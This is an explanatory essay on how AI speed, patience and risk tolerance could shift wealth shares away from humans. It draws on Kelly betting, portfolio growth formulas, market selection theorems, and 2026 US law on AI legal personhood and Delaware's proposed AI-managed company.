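# How AI speed and risk tolerance affect the economic position of humans

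## Wealth shares, growth rates and who counts as an owner

The economic position of humans in a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on whether AI systems think faster than people and accept risks that most people refuse. Either trait could make a fortune grow faster, and a fortune that outgrows the others for long enough eventually makes up most of the total wealth. It is harder to determine whether these traits do raise growth, how long such an advantage lasts, and whether people keep a claim on the proceeds. Those questions involve finance, growth theory and law.

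A party's wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that it holds, where wealth means assets minus debts. The party can be a single investor, the shareholders of one company or the whole human population. Its growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of its wealth. Economists use logarithms here because the rates add across years, so a fortune that grows at a logarithmic rate of 5 percent one year and 3 percent the next has grown by 8 percent in all on the same scale. Low logarithmic rates are close to ordinary percentage growth, but the difference widens at higher rates, and a logarithmic rate of 25 percent makes a fortune 28 percent larger after a year. The growth gap is the difference between two parties' growth rates, in percentage points.

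### From a growth gap to a wealth share

If two fortunes grow at steady rates, the ratio of the first to the second after some years equals the starting ratio multiplied by e^(gap × years), where e is about 2.718 and the gap is the first fortune's growth rate minus the second's. The growth rates affect the ratio only through this gap, so a boom that raises both fortunes by the same percentage does not change the ratio.

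A party that starts with 1 percent of all wealth will hold half once the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's has risen from 1/99 to 1. This happens when e^(gap × years) equals 99, so it takes ln(99) ÷ gap years, or about 4.6 divided by the gap. That is about 230 years with a gap of 2 percentage points and 23 years with a gap of 20.

| Growth gap | Share after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years to reach half |
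|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 230 |
| 5 points | 1.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 92 |
| 20 points | 6.9% | 60.0% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 23 |

The party's early share of wealth is a poor guide to its later share. With a gap of 5 points, it holds only a ninth of all wealth after 50 years but three fifths after 100, without any change in how it invests.

The starting share affects the wait less than the gap in growth rates does. A party that starts with 0.1 percent of wealth needs about 345 years to reach half at a gap of 2 percentage points, or 35 years at 20 points. Starting with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent lengthens the wait by half, while halving the gap doubles it.

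The weak assumption here is that the gap in growth rates stays steady. Logarithmic rates add up, so the sum of the yearly gaps determines the final ratio, and a large gap that closes soon has little effect. A gap of 20 percentage points a year for five years, followed by equal growth, raises the party's share from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, where it stays. A trading advantage produces this kind of temporary gap if rivals copy it within a few years, or if it depends on a small supply of bargains that runs out as the fortune grows.

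### What a growth rate consists of

A party that lives entirely off its wealth spends part of its return and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows at roughly the fraction reinvested times the rate of return. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that, similarly, an economy in which capital (machines, buildings, computers) is the only limit on output grows at the saving rate times output per unit of capital.

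Differences in saving alone can make one party's wealth grow faster than another's. If two parties both earn 6 percent, and one spends half its income while the other spends nothing, their wealth grows at about 3 and 6 percent. The party that spends nothing would then go from 1 percent of their combined wealth to half of it in about 150 years, without needing investment skill or an appetite for risk. Economists call the underlying trait patience, meaning how little a party discounts the future. An AI system with no household to support could be very patient, though it would still have to pay for chips and electricity.

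Most people do not live off their wealth, and saving from their wages makes it grow faster. Someone with $200,000 in assets, a 6 percent annual return and a $50,000 salary has an income of $62,000 a year. Saving a tenth of that income adds about 3 percent to the assets each year. Without the salary, saving a tenth of the remaining income adds 0.6 percent. AI that pushed down wages would therefore slow the growth of human wealth even if the AI never owned anything.

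The labour share is the fraction of output that goes to workers as pay. It has stayed roughly constant in industrialised countries for two centuries, but in many of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, AI that substitutes closely for workers lowers it, in some cases to zero. The human share of income is different because it also includes what people earn from owning capital. If people own all the capital, they still receive all the income, though very unevenly.

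The annual return depends on the profit from each round of investment and the number of rounds in a year. A merchant who clears 1 percent on each cargo earns about 4 percent a year by sending out four cargoes and about 12 percent by sending out twelve. Faster thinking can shorten each round, so the same money can be used more often. But it shortens only the time spent deciding. Ships still have to sail, and the merchant has to sell the twelfth cargo at the same price as the first to keep earning 1 percent on each.

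Finally, a person is risk-averse if they would turn down a gamble that on average neither gains nor loses money. Suppose someone with $100,000 has to toss a fair coin to win or lose $10,000. The most they would pay to avoid the toss measures how risk-averse they are. Economists write risk aversion relative to wealth as γ (gamma). In their standard model, a person with a γ of 1 would pay about $500, a person with a γ of 3 about $1,500, and a person with a γ of zero nothing.

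Risk tolerance is a willingness to accept more variable outcomes for a higher average. It can raise an investor's average return, because risky assets usually have to offer more before cautious investors will hold them. But large losses compound too, so a higher average return doesn't always make wealth grow faster. The Kelly rule (invest so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth) gives the level of risk beyond which taking more slows growth.

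### Who owns, and who decides

The party with 1 percent in the table could be several different things, and people who argue about AI and wealth often switch between them.

The owner whose wealth grows faster could be a group of people who own AI systems and direct them. AI speed and risk tolerance then raise the growth rate of those people's wealth. However wide the gap, humans together still hold all the wealth, but its division among them changes. In this case, the table shows inequality between people with good AI and people without it.

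Wealth could also be held in human names while an AI system makes the decisions. A small example is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened as an experiment in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna decides its stock and prices and hires its employees, as Quinn (2026) describes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The economist Anton Korinek argues in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that algorithms determine a growing number of corporate decisions, and that people who see machines only as objects they own overlook this influence. One example given there, software that builds portfolios for clients of the investment firm Vanguard, seems weak, because a client who chooses how much to save and can withdraw the money on any day has given up very little control.

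Saving and withdrawal decisions are a good test of who controls a fortune, because its growth depends on the patience and caution of whoever decides how much to reinvest, how much to risk and when to take money out. If the legal owner approves whatever an AI system proposes, year after year, the fortune grows according to the system's patience and caution rather than the owner's. Official statistics would show a human share of 100 percent whether the owner or the system made these decisions.

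Or an AI system could legally own the wealth, with no person able to demand a dividend or inherit the estate. The recorded human share would fall only in this case. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability for debts and a pool of assets separate from anyone else's, both of which companies already have (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

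Here, "AI owner" means any AI system that itself decides how wealth is used, whether by law or only in practice. An AI system that people both own and direct counts as a tool, regardless of its speed.

### What the law allows in 2026

Under US law, AI systems cannot own property in their own right because they are not legal persons, meaning entities that can hold rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons.

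Of the state laws that deny legal personhood to AI, Utah's is the most thorough. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, legislatures and rule-making state bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. Its definition covers the rights and obligations of both individuals and persons "other than an individual", so the ban applies to corporate as well as human personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute, quoted in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and any machine from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

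North Dakota is a doubtful fourth exclusion. AI Frontiers lists its law as a ban, but Liebman, who follows the bill through its amendment, reports that legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead. Three outright exclusions is therefore the safer count.

Other states have considered more explicit wording. In March 2026, a Missouri Senate committee heard a bill that would declare that AI cannot own property or serve as a company manager or director, as KBIA reported in *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would likewise rule out legal personhood for AI.

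The enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood change little for now, since AI systems never had the rights being withheld. AI Frontiers argues that the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The laws also leave a wide gap, because companies remain legal persons and the laws do not settle whether an AI system may run one.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may let a company run by an AI agent own property. The General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, presented the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez,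 2026). They write that an AIC could sue, take on obligations and hold or sell property at the agent's direction. The scheme would run as a supervised trial for 30 months. It is not yet law, and the law firm Fasken, in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), doesn't expect progress before legislators return in January 2027.

The draft separates control from ownership. The company owns the assets, and someone other than the agent always owns the company. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a news report on the plan, instead describes the agent itself as owning assets. Each AIC has exactly one "member", who must be a living human being or a Delaware corporation, partnership, trust or limited liability company, and never another AIC. The member has the right to the profits and to whatever remains after the company closes and pays its debts. An AIC that loses its member must dissolve, so it could not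 go on accumulating wealth without an owner.

Day to day, though, the agent would have considerable power over growth. It would run the business, and either the agent or the member could decide to pay out profits. If the member never asked for a payment, the agent would in effect decide whether to reinvest. The member could still withdraw money (as long as the company kept its minimum capital), alter or retrain the agent, or close the company at will. Whether an AIC counted as an AI owner would depend on whether its member ever used those powers.

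Full legal ownership by AI systems remains a proposal. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that giving advanced AI systems the right to own property and make contracts could help hold them legally accountable. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call personhood for frontier AI unjustified and disastrous.

### A smaller share of a larger total

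People's income can rise while their share of total income falls. Suppose people receive 99 of every 100 units of the world's income and AI owners receive 1. Human income then grows at 3 percent a year and AI owners' income at 13 percent, compounded continuously, while the number of people stays the same. After 60 years, human income has risen from 99 units to about 600, and total income from 100 to about 3,040. People's relative position has fallen sharply, from 99 percent of income to 20 percent, but their absolute position has improved, since the average person can buy six times as much.

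That favorable result assumes constant prices, but some goods, such as land, would become more expensive. The supply of land can barely grow, so buyers whose incomes grow faster can outbid everyone else for it. Suppose people and AI owners both spend a quarter of their income on land, the supply of land is fixed, and other prices stay constant. People's share of the land then falls with their share of income, to about a fifth of what it was, while they buy six times as much of everything else. Weighted by spending, their standard of living still rises to about 2.6 times its earlier level. It would fall only if land and other goods in fixed supply took more than about 53 percent of spending.

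According to the Darden article, Korinek takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent machines or enhanced humans might control so much of the economy's scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence. People in the example above avoid this because their income keeps growing at 3 percent and most of what they buy is not scarce in the way land is. If wages collapsed or energy became as contested as land, the same fall in relative position could also make them poorer in absolute terms.

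## Risk tolerance and the growth of wealth

Whether greater risk tolerance makes a party's wealth grow faster than others' depends on how much risk the party takes. Beyond a certain level of risk, its wealth can shrink over the years even if every bet it makes has favourable odds. A game with a biased coin shows where that level lies.

### Repeated bets and the Kelly rule

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time, and a player can bet on heads at even money, so that a win pays as much as a loss costs. In every round the player stakes the same fraction of current wealth, f. Each win multiplies the player's wealth by (1 + f) and each loss multiplies it by (1 − f). After W wins and L losses,

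final wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

One win and one loss at the same percentage stake leave a bettor with less than they started with. At a stake of 20 percent of wealth, they multiply wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of 4 percent. At 40 percent, they multiply it by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, a loss of 16 percent. Doubling the stake doubles the average gain per round but quadruples this loss, so as the stake grows, the loss eventually outweighs the gain.

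Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many rounds the proportion of wins settles near 60 percent, and the growth rate per round settles near

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Growth peaks at the stake f where a slight increase no longer changes growth. This happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any even-money bet with a chance p of winning above one half, the same steps give a stake of 2p − 1, which is the Kelly rule for a single bet.

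The rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a Bell Labs paper on communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire before the bookmakers hear the results. With fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. Growth therefore depends on how much more accurate the gambler's predictions are than those implied by the odds. A gambler who could call the coin correctly 65 percent of the time would stake 30 percent of their money each round, and it would grow by 4.6 percent a round. At 60 percent accuracy, the maximum growth is 2.0 percent a round.

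Misjudging the odds does as much damage as recklessness. A player who follows the Kelly rule exactly, but believes the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent, will bet 40 percent of their wealth on each toss and lose money over time.

### Average and typical fortunes

The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 rounds. The typical result is the median, which half of players match or exceed.

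| Stake each round | Growth rate per round | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $9,500 | $2,280 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $266 billion | $12 |

A larger stake always raises the average, because every dollar staked gains 20 cents on average. But the typical player does best by staking 20 percent and loses half the money by staking 40 percent. The $266 billion average comes almost entirely from runs of luck too rare to see in practice. About half of it depends on getting 233 or more heads in 300 flips, which has a chance well below one in a billion. Even a million players would probably average far less than $266 billion, since none of them would be lucky enough.

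In the extreme case, players stake everything on every round. After ten rounds, 0.6 percent of them have 1,024 times their starting money and the other 99.4 percent have nothing, so the mean is about six times the starting money. Kelly remarked that this average would be little comfort to a gambler who was almost certain to be broke.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated version of this coin. They told the players the odds and capped winnings at $250, but revealed the size of the cap only to players who came close to it. Twenty-eight percent went bust, and only 21 percent reached the cap. In simulations, 95 percent of players who steadily staked between 10 and 20 percent of their money on each flip reached it.

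The players' main problem was erratic betting. Eighteen of them staked everything on a single flip, and two thirds bet on tails at some point. Excessive caution mattered less, since the average stake was 15 percent. A machine that kept to one sensible stake would have beaten most of the players without being more tolerant of risk. It is less certain that this carries over to investing, because investors do not know the true odds and usually have more than $25 to lose.

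Growth also depends on whether an investor stakes a fraction of wealth or a fixed sum. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online note hosted at Stanford, considers a player with $100 who bets $1 on each of 300 flips and gains $60 on average. Staking 20 percent of current wealth on each flip would typically turn the same $100 into about $42,000. An investor with constant absolute risk aversion behaves like the player who always bets $1, putting no more money at risk as the fortune grows. The extra yearly gain from taking risk stays about the same in dollars, so it shrinks towards zero as a percentage of wealth.

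The argument against large stakes also depends on reinvestment. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest the winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest average payoff, because this week's loss does not reduce next week's stake.

### From coins to portfolios

Investors usually choose how much of their wealth to put in risky assets and how much to keep safe. Let x be the fraction in a risky asset, r the safe rate of interest, m the extra average return on the risky asset and σ its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. If prices move without sudden jumps and the investor keeps x constant, wealth grows at a rate of

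r + xm − x²σ²/2.

The gain from risk rises in proportion to x, but the penalty rises with its square, as it did with the coin. In the standard model, an investor with risk aversion γ chooses x = m/(γσ²). Writing S for m/σ, the reward per unit of risk, and substituting gives

growth = r + S²(1/γ − 1/(2γ²)).

The following figures illustrate the formula for S = 0.4. They are not forecasts.

| Risk aversion γ | Portfolio volatility | Average return above the safe rate | Growth above the safe rate |
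|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 5.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 20% | 8 points | 6 points |
| 1 | 40% | 16 points | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 80% | 32 points | 0 points |

Wealth grows fastest for an investor with γ = 1, known as the Kelly investor. Someone with a γ of 0.5 takes twice as much risk as the Kelly investor and doubles the average return, but their wealth grows only at the safe rate. Below 0.5, it grows more slowly than the safe rate. An AI system that aimed only to maximize average wealth would have a γ of zero and would borrow as much as anyone was willing to lend it.

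With an S of 0.4, the Kelly investor's wealth grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of a fairly cautious investor with a γ of 3. A Kelly investor who starts with 1 percent of all wealth, in a world where everyone else has a γ of 3, typically needs about 130 years to hold half. But 0.4 is a generous value for S. Haghani and Dewey put the return on US shares over 50 years at a little over 5 percent after inflation, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent, which gives a ratio of about a third even before subtracting the safe rate. They report that many observers expect a ratio closer to 0.2 in future. Because the formula contains the square of S, halving S to 0.2 cuts the gap in growth to 0.9 points and increases the time needed to more than 500 years.

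Many investors who admire the Kelly rule bet only a fraction of what it recommends. Betting half, or "half Kelly", corresponds to a γ of 2 and keeps three quarters of the extra growth with half the volatility. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent on the money staked. Starting from $1,000, the typical full Kelly run finished with about $17,300 and the typical half Kelly run with about $8,000. But the worst full Kelly run ended with $18, and 13 percent of full Kelly runs made no money, compared with under 5 percent of half Kelly runs.

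### Would Kelly investors end up owning everything?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality once machines can replace human labour, applies this mathematics to ownership. Suppose that everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and that some people invest in a roughly Kelly-like way. Some technicalities aside, the probability that those people own at least 99 percent of the world, or any other share short of the whole, approaches 1 over time.

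Equal saving is a strong assumption, because a difference in spending can cancel the extra growth from taking more risk. A Kelly investor who spends 5 percent of wealth a year accumulates wealth more slowly than an investor with a γ of 3 who spends 1 percent. The Kelly investor gains 3.6 percentage points of growth from taking more risk but spends four points more. If S were 0.2, spending one extra point would cancel the gain. Theories of market selection therefore rank investors by a survival index that accounts for patience as well as attitudes to risk.

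Unequal investment opportunities can also reverse the result. If the Kelly investor has an S of 0.4, the wealth of a cautious investor with a γ of 3 grows faster once better information or deals raise the cautious investor's S above about 0.54. Trammell and Patel expect AI to even out investment skill among people who can pay for the same quality of advice. They also expect large investors to keep privileged access to private companies, in which case the eventual owners would be the Kelly-like investors who were already rich.

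An investor can depart slightly from the rule and lose little growth, because growth changes little around its peak. With an S of 0.4, an investor with a γ of 1.2 gains 7.8 points over the safe rate, compared with 8 for one who follows the rule exactly. With an advantage that small, the exact follower would need about 2,000 years to go from 1 percent of wealth to half. In practice, the winners would be a broad group of fairly bold investors.

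The Kelly rule is hard to follow for long enough to benefit from it. An investor who follows it exactly has an even chance that their fortune will at some point fall to half its starting value, relative to money in a safe account. For a more cautious investor, with a γ of 3, the chance is about 3 percent. People who panic and sell after such a loss do not get the growth that the formula predicts, and neither do families whose heirs prefer to spend the money. Trammell and Patel count the ability to commit to a plan among the traits of those who will end up with most of the wealth, and note that AI agents may be much easier to bind to a plan. This ability may give AI a more lasting advantage than a willingness to take risks, because people can have software run a risky strategy for them but can still change their minds and stop it.

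The theorem also concerns the very long run. If a Kelly investor and a cautious one with a γ of 3 hold the same risky asset with an S of 0.4, the Kelly investor has about a 75 percent chance of being ahead after 25 years and a 95 percent chance after about 150 years. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the long run can be very long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, but that a moderate number of rounds is enough when risk is low.

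Someone far behind the leaders may not have that long. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a significant share of future wealth, and don't already have one, to take unusual risks, but warn that they will probably go bust. In the coin game, a player who must multiply $25 a thousandfold in ten rounds can't do it by staking 20 percent each time, since even ten straight wins would produce only about $155. Staking everything each round has a 0.6 percent chance of success. This is a reasonable plan only for someone who values a large share and hardly cares about the difference between a small share and none.

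### Growth is not the same as welfare

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that people should not adopt the Kelly rule merely because it wins in the long run. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, argued against the belief that maximising growth at each step comes close to maximising a person's expected utility, meaning the average value that the person places on the possible outcomes. Maximising growth does this only for people whose taste for risk matches the rule, however many rounds there are.

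In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated the point with three investors he called Tom, Dick and Harriet. Each can hold cash or a share that is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value in every period. Dick has a γ of 1 and puts half his money in the share, and his wealth grows at about 22 percent a period. Harriet has a γ of 2 and invests two ninths of her money, and her wealth grows at about 16 percent. Tom has a γ of 0.5 and invests everything. His average wealth more than doubles each period, but his growth rate is zero. If Harriet copied Dick, she would probably become richer, but however many periods she played, she would be worse off by her own standards because the bad outcomes would be worse.

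The same disagreement can look absurd in the coin game. For someone with a γ of 3, playing 300 rounds at the Kelly stake is as good as receiving about 5 cents for certain, although the typical result is $10,500 and only about 4 percent of players finish with less than their original $25. That person would prefer to stake about 7 percent of their money each round, which is as good as receiving about $190 for certain. The 5-cent valuation comes mainly from runs with about 120 heads or fewer, which have a chance below one in a hundred billion. Few people's choices can depend on outcomes that rare. Samuelson's logic is sound, but in very long games the standard measure of risk aversion gives extreme weight to events that almost certainly will not happen.

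Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as theory but defends the rule as a practical tool. He also quotes a more direct reply from the economist Harry Markowitz. If two investors each keep to a fixed mix of assets, the one whose mix has the higher expected logarithm of return will, with probability one, eventually be ahead and stay ahead for ever. Markowitz thinks it fair to call that doing better in the long run, but grants that it does not tell someone with a finite life and bills to pay how to invest. He adds that, as the investment period lengthens, the rule becomes optimal for someone who values the growth rate achieved rather than the final sum.

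The two camps agree on who ends up with the larger share. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson concedes that the growth-maximiser will almost certainly beat him if they play for long enough, but he does not mind. Cautious people would likewise have no reason to regret their choices if AI owners or bolder neighbours pulled ahead, as long as their comfort depends on what they can buy. They would have reason for regret if others became rich enough to outbid them for land or influence elections.

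### Why some risk-lovers are very rich

Many of the richest people took enormous risks, but their success is weak evidence of how a typical investor with a similar portfolio would fare, because they were singled out after they had succeeded. Ziemba lists George Soros and Warren Buffett among investors who behave as if they followed the full Kelly rule. In September 2008, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras made up half of the share portfolio that Soros's fund reported.

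Araujo, Gama and Kehoe (2023), in *Risk Loving and Fat Tails in the Wealth Distribution*, model an economy in which risk-lovers mostly lose but also hold the largest fortunes. The economy has equal numbers of risk-averse and risk-loving families. It has two kinds of asset, and only one, chosen at random, pays out in each generation. Risk-averse families hold both kinds equally, so they face no risk. Risk-loving families bet everything on one kind, and in every generation half of them lose all they invested. The losers' heirs start with only the fixed sum that every young person receives.

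Suppose that this fixed sum is 1 unit, and that each winning bet leaves the heir with 1.8 times the parent's wealth plus the new unit (the model allows any multiplier below 2). In the long run, half of the risk-loving families have 1 unit, a quarter have 2.8 and an eighth have about 6. Every risk-averse family has 10, which is more than seven eighths of the risk-loving families have. About one in 500 risk-loving families has won at least nine bets in a row and has 445 units or more.

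The average risk-loving family also has exactly 10 units. Taking risks doesn't raise the average return in this model, and both types leave the same fraction of their wealth to their heirs, so risk-taking changes which risk-lovers are rich but doesn't raise their share of wealth as a group. If risk-loving AI owners entered this economy, they might hold the largest fortunes without increasing their collective share of wealth.

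This result depends heavily on the fixed starting sum, which lets every ruined family start again, much as wages do for a bankrupt entrepreneur. An AI owner with no wage and no backer could not start again after its first loss, and a group of such owners would keep shrinking unless someone funded new ones.

### Independent and shared risks

A group can sometimes take risks that would ruin any member who took them alone. Suppose a thousand traders share one fund. In each round they split it equally, each stakes 40 percent of their portion on a separate coin, and they pool the money again. Almost exactly 60 percent of them win each round, so the fund grows by close to 8 percent. If they all bet on the same coin, each trader faces the same odds as before, but in the long run the fund shrinks by 0.2 percent a round, as a lone player's wealth would.

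Biologists and economists have found the same distinction in evolution. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) compares two types of creature that have either a high or a low number of offspring, with equal probability. In the first type, each individual's luck is separate, and the population grows according to the average of the two numbers. In the second, one event decides the result for everyone, and growth depends on the average of their logarithms, which gives a lower rate. If the possible numbers are 2 and 0.5, the first population grows by 25 percent a generation and the second does not grow. Natural selection should therefore favour individuals who dislike shared risks more than private ones. Robson and Robalino cite laboratory experiments in which people show this difference.

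Hans-Werner Sinn and Alfons Weichenrieder argued in 1993 that selection under shared risk favours creatures that maximise the expected logarithm of their resources, as a Kelly investor does. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003), Sinn proved the stronger result that a population with any clearly different attitude to risk almost certainly shrinks to nothing relative to the logarithmic one. Even creatures that maximise their average number of offspring meet this fate. Their expected population is larger, but only because of a few improbable histories in which they flourish. Sinn concludes that individuals facing separate risks can be nearly risk-neutral when many others carry the same genes, because the gains of some offset the losses of others.

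Robson and Robalino explain that the distinction disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously at rates that do not depend on age. In that model, conditions change the growth rate itself, and growth rates average out over time. The distinction generally returns when age matters, for instance because the young cannot reproduce. It should hold for investors who reinvest after each gain or loss, because their position is much like that of creatures that breed in generations.

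Many copies of one AI model, funded from a common account, resemble the thousand traders. If their errors were independent, an owner could let each copy take large risks and still get steady growth. But copies share the same weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. A thousand copies that invest in a thousand different companies could all lose money together if they rely on the same mistaken forecast of demand.

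Even a modest correlation between the copies' bets lowers the best stake. In the coin game with a very large number of copies and fully separate coins, the fund grows fastest when every copy stakes everything. If all the copies bet on the same coin in one round out of ten, chosen at random, staking everything is certain to ruin the fund eventually, and the best stake falls to 79 percent. It falls to 36 percent if they share a coin in half of the rounds, and to 20 percent, the same as for a lone player, if they always share one.

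Rare shared disasters are the easiest to underestimate, because they barely affect the average. Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year and kills 97 percent of the population. It adds about one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death but takes about 3.5 points off the population's long-run growth rate. A fault with the same yearly chance of wiping out 97 percent of the money managed by one AI model would slow the money's growth by the same amount, erasing nearly all of the growth gap between the Kelly investor and the cautious one. The owner could reduce this loss by dividing the money among models with different weaknesses, but not by running more copies of the same model.

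## Which investors survive in competitive markets

An investor can use the Kelly rule to grow a fortune at given odds. In a financial market, the odds depend on prices, which depend on what everyone else is buying. When bold or well-informed investors grow rich, their purchases push up the prices of the assets they favour, so each further dollar they invest earns less. Economists therefore use models in which investors' trades set the prices to work out who ends up with the wealth.

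The market selection hypothesis holds that trade moves wealth from people who misjudge the future to people who judge it well, until the accurate investors own nearly everything. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace it to a debate about whether companies maximise profits. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to do so. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied in the early 1950s that this hardly matters, because companies that happen to act like profit-maximisers gain resources and the others shrink. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to shares, arguing that investors who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and their forecasts would increasingly influence prices.

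Economists didn't check the argument formally for decades, and when they did, they found that it holds only under fairly strict conditions. Even the original claim about companies is doubtful. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a company which maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually, while companies that follow other rules have a chance of lasting for ever.

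### How trade moves wealth to better forecasters

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Investors can buy two claims, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. Ann correctly believes the chance of heads is 60 percent, and Bob believes it is 70 percent. Both have a γ of 1, save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings between the claims in proportion to their beliefs. If they start equally rich, the heads claim costs 65 cents, the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

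When heads comes up, Ann gets back 92 percent of her stake and Bob 108 percent. When tails comes up, Ann gets 114 percent and Bob 86 percent. Over many rounds, Ann's wealth outgrows Bob's by an average of

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3),

or about 2.3 percent a round. Had she started with 1 percent of their combined wealth, she would typically hold half after about 200 rounds. Economists call this quantity the relative entropy of Bob's belief, and use it to measure how far a belief lies from the truth. It rises steeply with the error. If Bob believed that the chance of heads was 80 percent, he would fall behind by 10.5 percent a round.

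As Ann's share grows, the price of the heads claim moves from 65 cents towards 60. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this market change exactly as a statistician's probabilities for the two beliefs would if the statistician updated them after each toss. But the market cannot do better than its best forecaster, so if everyone is wrong, prices settle on the least wrong belief.

An investor does not need to forecast well to keep a share of wealth in this market. Someone who divides their savings in the same proportions as the prices, 65 percent on heads and 35 percent on tails, gets back what they staked whichever way the coin lands. They can do this every round without knowing anything about the coin, while Ann takes money from Bob. Index funds work in much the same way, and they offer people a simple defence against AI investors with better forecasts. This defence works only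 if people save as much as everyone else and can buy every kind of asset. It would fail if the best returns came from private companies closed to ordinary investors.

### What economists have proved

In 1992 Blume and Easley studied investors who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. The investor whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate wins. One example is an investor who saves at least as much as anyone else and bets in line with the true probabilities. This is the Kelly rule again, except that the competing investors now set the prices. Rational investors whose taste for risk leads them away from the Kelly rule can lose everything to irrational investors who happen to follow it more closely.

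Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let investors choose how much to save. Attitudes to risk then dropped out of the result. In an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits, an investor's fate depends on patience and accuracy alone. The investor with the highest value of

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs

survives, and everyone with a lower value vanishes. The discount factor is the value that an investor places on consumption in the next round, as a fraction of the same consumption now.

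Patience can therefore make up for bad judgement. Suppose Bob has a discount factor of 0.98 and Ann has one of 0.95. On a percentage scale, Bob scores −2.0 for impatience and −2.3 for his wrong beliefs, a total of −4.3. Ann scores −5.1, all of it for impatience. Bob therefore ends up with all the wealth, and the price of the heads claim stays at 70 cents.

Both theorems assume complete markets, in which investors can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley give an example without complete markets, in which two people can save only by buying a single asset that doubles their money. One of them knows this, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the accurate investor saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Because both earn the same return, the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls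 from half to less than 2 percent within ten periods. The accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist's mistake. In a fuller version of the example, adding such a bet reverses the outcome. Blume and Easley admit that the numbers are contrived, but real markets do lack many such bets.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann raised a different objection in 1991. They argued that although almost every overconfident trader falls behind, a few get so lucky and grow so rich that the group's share of wealth rises. Blume and Easley call this a misuse of the law of large numbers, because it works only for an infinite number of traders. In any finite group, every overconfident trader's share eventually shrinks to nothing, and so does the group's. This can take a long time in a very large group, because more of its members have long runs of luck.

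### The survival index in a growing economy

Those theorems do not cover an economy that keeps growing. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, showed that attitudes to risk matter again there. Each investor has a survival index, and only the investor with the lowest index survives:

survival index = ρ + γg + b²/2.

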